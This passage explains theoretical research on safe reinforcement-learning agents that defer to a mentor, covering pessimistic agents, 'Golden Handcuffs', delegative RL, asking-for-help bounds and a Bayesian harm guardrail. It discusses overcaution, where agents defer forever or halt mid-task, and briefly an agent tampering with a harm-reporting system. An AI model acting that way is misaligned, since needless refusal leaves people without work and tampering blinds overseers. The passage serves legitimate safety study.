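Suppose four models have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. With β = 0.95, the agent plans for the worst of the top three. If Y is 0.5, X is 0.8 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the probability that the agent asks is 0.3/2, or 15%. If X exceeds Y by only 0.02, the probability is 1%.

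Because Z can be arbitrarily close to zero, the agent keeps asking for help as long as the mentor has even a small advantage. The mentor's actions then give the agent the data it needs to catch up.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of asking for help tends to zero. They assume that the true environment is among the world-models, the mentor's policy is among the mentor-models, and real rewards stay above some positive minimum. The two policies are compared from the agent's current situation, so an agent that had already ruined its prospects could still meet this standard, and a separate theorem covers protection against ruin.

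The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

### Never the first to cause an event

The safety theorem applies to any event E that a program can detect from the history within set limits on time and memory. The designer doesn't have to describe the event to the agent. With a probability of at least

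1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)),

the agent is never the first to cause E. If E ever happens, the mentor chose the action that caused it the first time.

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world-model μ. The constant c_E refers to a "disaster version" of μ, which is identical to μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. It is the prior weight of the disaster version divided by that of μ, so c_E w(μ) is simply the disaster version's own prior weight. If that is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the bound is

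1 − 0.00001/0.001 = 0.99.

The guarantee falls to 90% at β = 0.9999 and to zero at β = 0.999, even though the agent still allows for 99.9% of its beliefs. Events that take longer to describe need a higher β. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, then for an event that takes ten more bits to describe, the model in which it leads to disaster has about a thousandth of the weight, so β must be about a thousand times closer to 1 to give the same guarantee.

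The proof uses the ratio between the two weights. Until E happens, μ and its disaster version give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor and the ratio stays at c_E.

Bad luck can lower the truth's weight, but the chance that it ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. This follows from the same argument about a gambler's wealth that underlies confidence sequences. In the example, the disaster version's weight would have to fall a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.00001, and if that version is true, the chance of this is at most 1%.

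As long as the model's weight stays above 1 − β, the agent must include it, because the other models' weights sum to less than β. Any plan whose next action causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses a plan with a higher worst-case value or, if there is none, asks the mentor.

The same 99% covers every event whose disaster version starts with a weight of at least 0.001. The guarantee for any of these events can fail only if the truth's weight falls at least a hundredfold, so the agent doesn't have to split its error allowance between them. But the weights add up to 1, so at most 1,000 models can start with a weight of at least 0.001, and a designer can't give this level of protection against every conceivable event.

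### Why ordinary experience does not reduce this caution

The value of c_E stays constant, which is the important fact for a schedule. An agent can act safely for a million steps without learning anything about whether E would be a disaster, because both hypotheses predicted those steps equally well.

Experience can even increase this caution. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and its disaster version with 0.001. If the data rule out every other model, the two end up with weights of 91% and 9%. An agent with β = 0.95 would still have to plan for the disaster version.

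Cohen and Hutter suggest using this to strengthen the guarantee. The mentor could choose all the actions for an initial period, and the posterior at the end would become the new prior. If the truth's weight rises to 0.9 and the disaster version's to 0.09, a β of 0.9991 is enough for a 99% guarantee.

Only an occurrence of E removes the caution. If the mentor causes E and a positive reward follows, the disaster version's weight drops to zero at once, because it predicted zero reward with certainty. A less extreme hypothesis loses weight gradually. If it gives each occurrence of E a one in ten chance of disaster, every harmless occurrence multiplies its weight relative to the true hypothesis by 0.9, so reducing that relative weight a thousandfold takes 66 occurrences.

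A penalty that shrinks with the agent's total experience would therefore remove this protection without any evidence that E is safe. Caution about an event should depend on what happened when that event, or something informative about it, occurred.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Cohen and Hutter don't say how quickly requests become rare or how quickly performance approaches the mentor's. They note that regret bounds are impossible in completely general environments because of traps. No one can compute the agent's posterior when the list of models is large enough to make the theorem interesting. The guarantee also fails if the true model isn't on the list, a weakness it shares with other Bayesian methods.

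Cohen has also warned that an agent with β high enough to be safe might always defer to the mentor. The theorem on requests rules this out in the limit, but it gives no rate at which requests decline, so the agent could still defer for longer than anyone would use it.

In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes the same difficulty. The agent can't act if every action has a plausible story in which it ends badly. Examples from a mentor can rule out some of these stories. Cohen also suggests making the agent pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and neutral about the rest. The post calls excessive caution a "graceful failure". That is fair if the agent can stop safely, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may do harm.

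The post outlines a more practical version that replaces the explicit set of world-models with a learned adversary. The adversary has to fit the data almost as well as the best model does, but within that limit it gives the agent the lowest rewards it can. The agent trains against the adversary's predictions. Letting the adversary fit the data less closely makes the agent more pessimistic, as raising β does.

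### A fixed timetable for asking

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler agent with an explicit schedule. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes rewards as low as −L are possible. It maximizes its average expected reward instead of planning for the worst model. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose.

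Suppose L is 100, familiar behaviour earns 0.9 per step, and a new plan would earn 1 per step if it worked and −100 if it failed. The new plan is worth trying only if its chance of failure is below 0.1/101, or about 0.1%.

The agent lets a mentor act whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. At step t, it also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps. These random handovers let it discover good strategies it would be too cautious to try alone. The next table shows how often the random handovers would put a mentor in control.

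| Step | Chance of starting a handover | Length at γ = 0.99 | Share of steps under a mentor, γ = 0.99 | Share at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% | 56% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% | 19% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% | 3% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% | 0.5% |

The share of time the agent depends on its mentors tends to zero, but an agent that plans about 100 steps ahead would still depend on them most of the time after a million steps. A human could not provide that much help, though a trusted program might.

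Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are clearly worse than the best mentor's grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also prove that the agent's own policy doesn't trigger any sufficiently simple event before a mentor does. They describe this safety bound as tighter than the one for Cohen and Hutter's agent, which also depended on the environment's complexity.

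The analysis also shows that confidence about the distant future is a poor basis for a schedule. Under a prior over all computable environments, an agent's confidence that it will never receive a negative reward can grow more slowly than any computable function. The proof therefore relies on confidence about the near future, which usually grows much sooner.

### Learning from what the mentor avoids

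Kosoy gets explicit rates by making stronger assumptions. The environment is one of N known MDPs with finitely many states and actions. The mentor, which Kosoy calls an advisor, never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with probability above some ε. An earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, contrasts this assumption about the advisor with a previous version, in which the best action had to be the advisor's most likely choice.

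Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor. At the start of each block of time, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action is safe, because one of those hypotheses is true and the mentor never enters traps. If not, the agent asks the mentor to act.

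The agent learns from the mentor's answers even when the mentor avoids the action being considered. Suppose that an action is either the best one available or a trap, and that ε is 0.1, so the mentor takes the action at least 10% of the time if it is the best. If the agent asks 50 times in the same state and the mentor never takes the action, the odds that it is the best fall to at most about 0.5% of what they were. If the mentor does take it, the agent knows that it isn't a trap.

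Cohen and Hutter's agent can't learn this way because it keeps separate beliefs about the world and the mentor. A mentor who never presses a button gives it no evidence that the button is dangerous. Its guarantee needs weaker assumptions about the mentor, but the agent learns less from each answer.

Kosoy's agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Otherwise it would have to keep asking because of hypotheses that are almost certainly false. The chance of discarding the truth is at most η(N−1), which is about 1% for 100 hypotheses and η = 0.0001. Each request provides information of at least the order of ηε, and the agent starts with only ln N to learn, so the number of requests is at most of order

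ln N/(ηε).

The designer sets η in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4), so an agent with a longer horizon continues to consider hypotheses that are less likely. If we ignore constants, total regret then grows as the effective horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of requests grows as the effective horizon to the power 1/4. This gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 requests for a horizon of 10,000 steps, and a regret of one million and 100 requests for a horizon of 100 million steps.

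Both bounds contain a factor of N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even counting only this factor, the horizon must exceed a trillion steps before the regret bound falls below the worst possible regret. The designer must also know the discount factor in advance, because the thresholds depend on it. Kosoy's results are purely theoretical.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A finite list of hypotheses is unrealistic for most real tasks. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces Bayesian inference with a measure of similarity between situations.

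In their model, an agent sees an input in each of T rounds and chooses an action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, so the chance of avoiding one in all T rounds is the product of the payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor therefore has to tend to zero, not just its average risk per round.

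The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. To use an answer in another situation, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor's action for input x′ is used for input x, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most

L × (distance between x and x′).

This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose requests become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and that which of two actions is safe can differ from one section to the next. With L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. It guesses wrong about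 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 0.001%.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. To limit how often it is wrong, the agent uses a standard algorithm called Hedge, which puts weights on the policies in the class and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. To limit how bad each mistake can be, the agent also asks the mentor for help whenever the input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

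*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to MDPs in which some actions are irreversible. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting point. If the agent enters a trap the mentor would avoid, every later step counts against it, unlike in Cohen and Hutter's comparison.

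With n measurements describing each state, both the regret and the number of requests are at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to logarithms. The agent asks when the distance to the nearest relevant example exceeds T^(−1/(n+1)). The next table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Measurements n | Distance that triggers a request, T = 1 million | Share of steps with a request, T = 1 million | Share, T = 1 trillion |
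|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 93% | 87% |

The distance threshold stays the same throughout a deployment, so a situation unlike any the mentor has addressed still prompts a request late in the run. Requests become rarer because the mentor's answers gradually cover the space of situations. A longer deployment needs a stricter threshold because the agent has more chances to make a fatal mistake.

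The rates are poor when n is large, for the same reason that Wasserstein sets shrink slowly in many dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say the 2025 algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and its version of Hedge takes a lot of computation. They suggest that starting with a stored dataset could considerably reduce the number of requests. Neither paper includes experiments.

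The agent in these papers also ignores rewards and learns only to imitate the mentor, so it has no way to find a better policy than the mentor's. Kosoy's agent can approach optimal behaviour even with an imperfect mentor because it also learns about the environment.

### Bounding the probability of harm

An agent can also use its posterior to decide whether an action is safe enough to take without help. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm when the true theory of the world is unknown but has positive prior probability.

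They rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory stays in the set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 2%, 30% and 90%, respectively. With α = 0.05, the set contains the top three, so the bound is 30%, the highest harm probability among them. Averaging over all four, weighted by posterior probability, would give about 4%.

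If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1−δ, the true theory always stays in the set, and the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest prediction in the set. This holds even if the data are correlated. α can stay fixed while the bound changes with the data, just as the level of a posterior percentile can. If the data are independent, the bound eventually needs only the prediction of one theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Bengio and colleagues don't say how much data that takes.

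Ordinary experience can never distinguish between some theories. Suppose that under one theory the data show when harm occurs, and under another they show when the recording system reports harm. The ratio of the theories' probabilities stays constant until the system first fails, as it does for Cohen and Hutter's disaster version. If α is small enough, the set keeps both theories. An agent could then avoid even a first act of tampering with the system, provided that tampering is harmful under the first theory.

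Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated bandit with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depended on which of its features matched a hidden list. A reward above a set limit made the bandit explode. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was above a threshold. Each episode lasted up to 25 rounds, but ended early if the bandit exploded or the guardrail blocked every arm.

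Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a small α blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the posterior. There were 1,024 equally likely hidden lists, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below 0.00005, at which the agent can do very little.

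The threshold for each action also has to be lower when the agent takes more actions. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Keeping the total risk to 5% over 25 actions would require a threshold of about 0.2%.

The tests also show why a bound should be checked separately on dangerous actions. With a large α, the risk estimates averaged over all actions were too high more often than the theory guaranteed, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimates were usually too low.

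Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit overcaution. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions are harmful. The researchers suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as a possible remedy. In the bandit, the agent could have asked such a mentor for help whenever the guardrail blocked every arm, instead of ending the episode.
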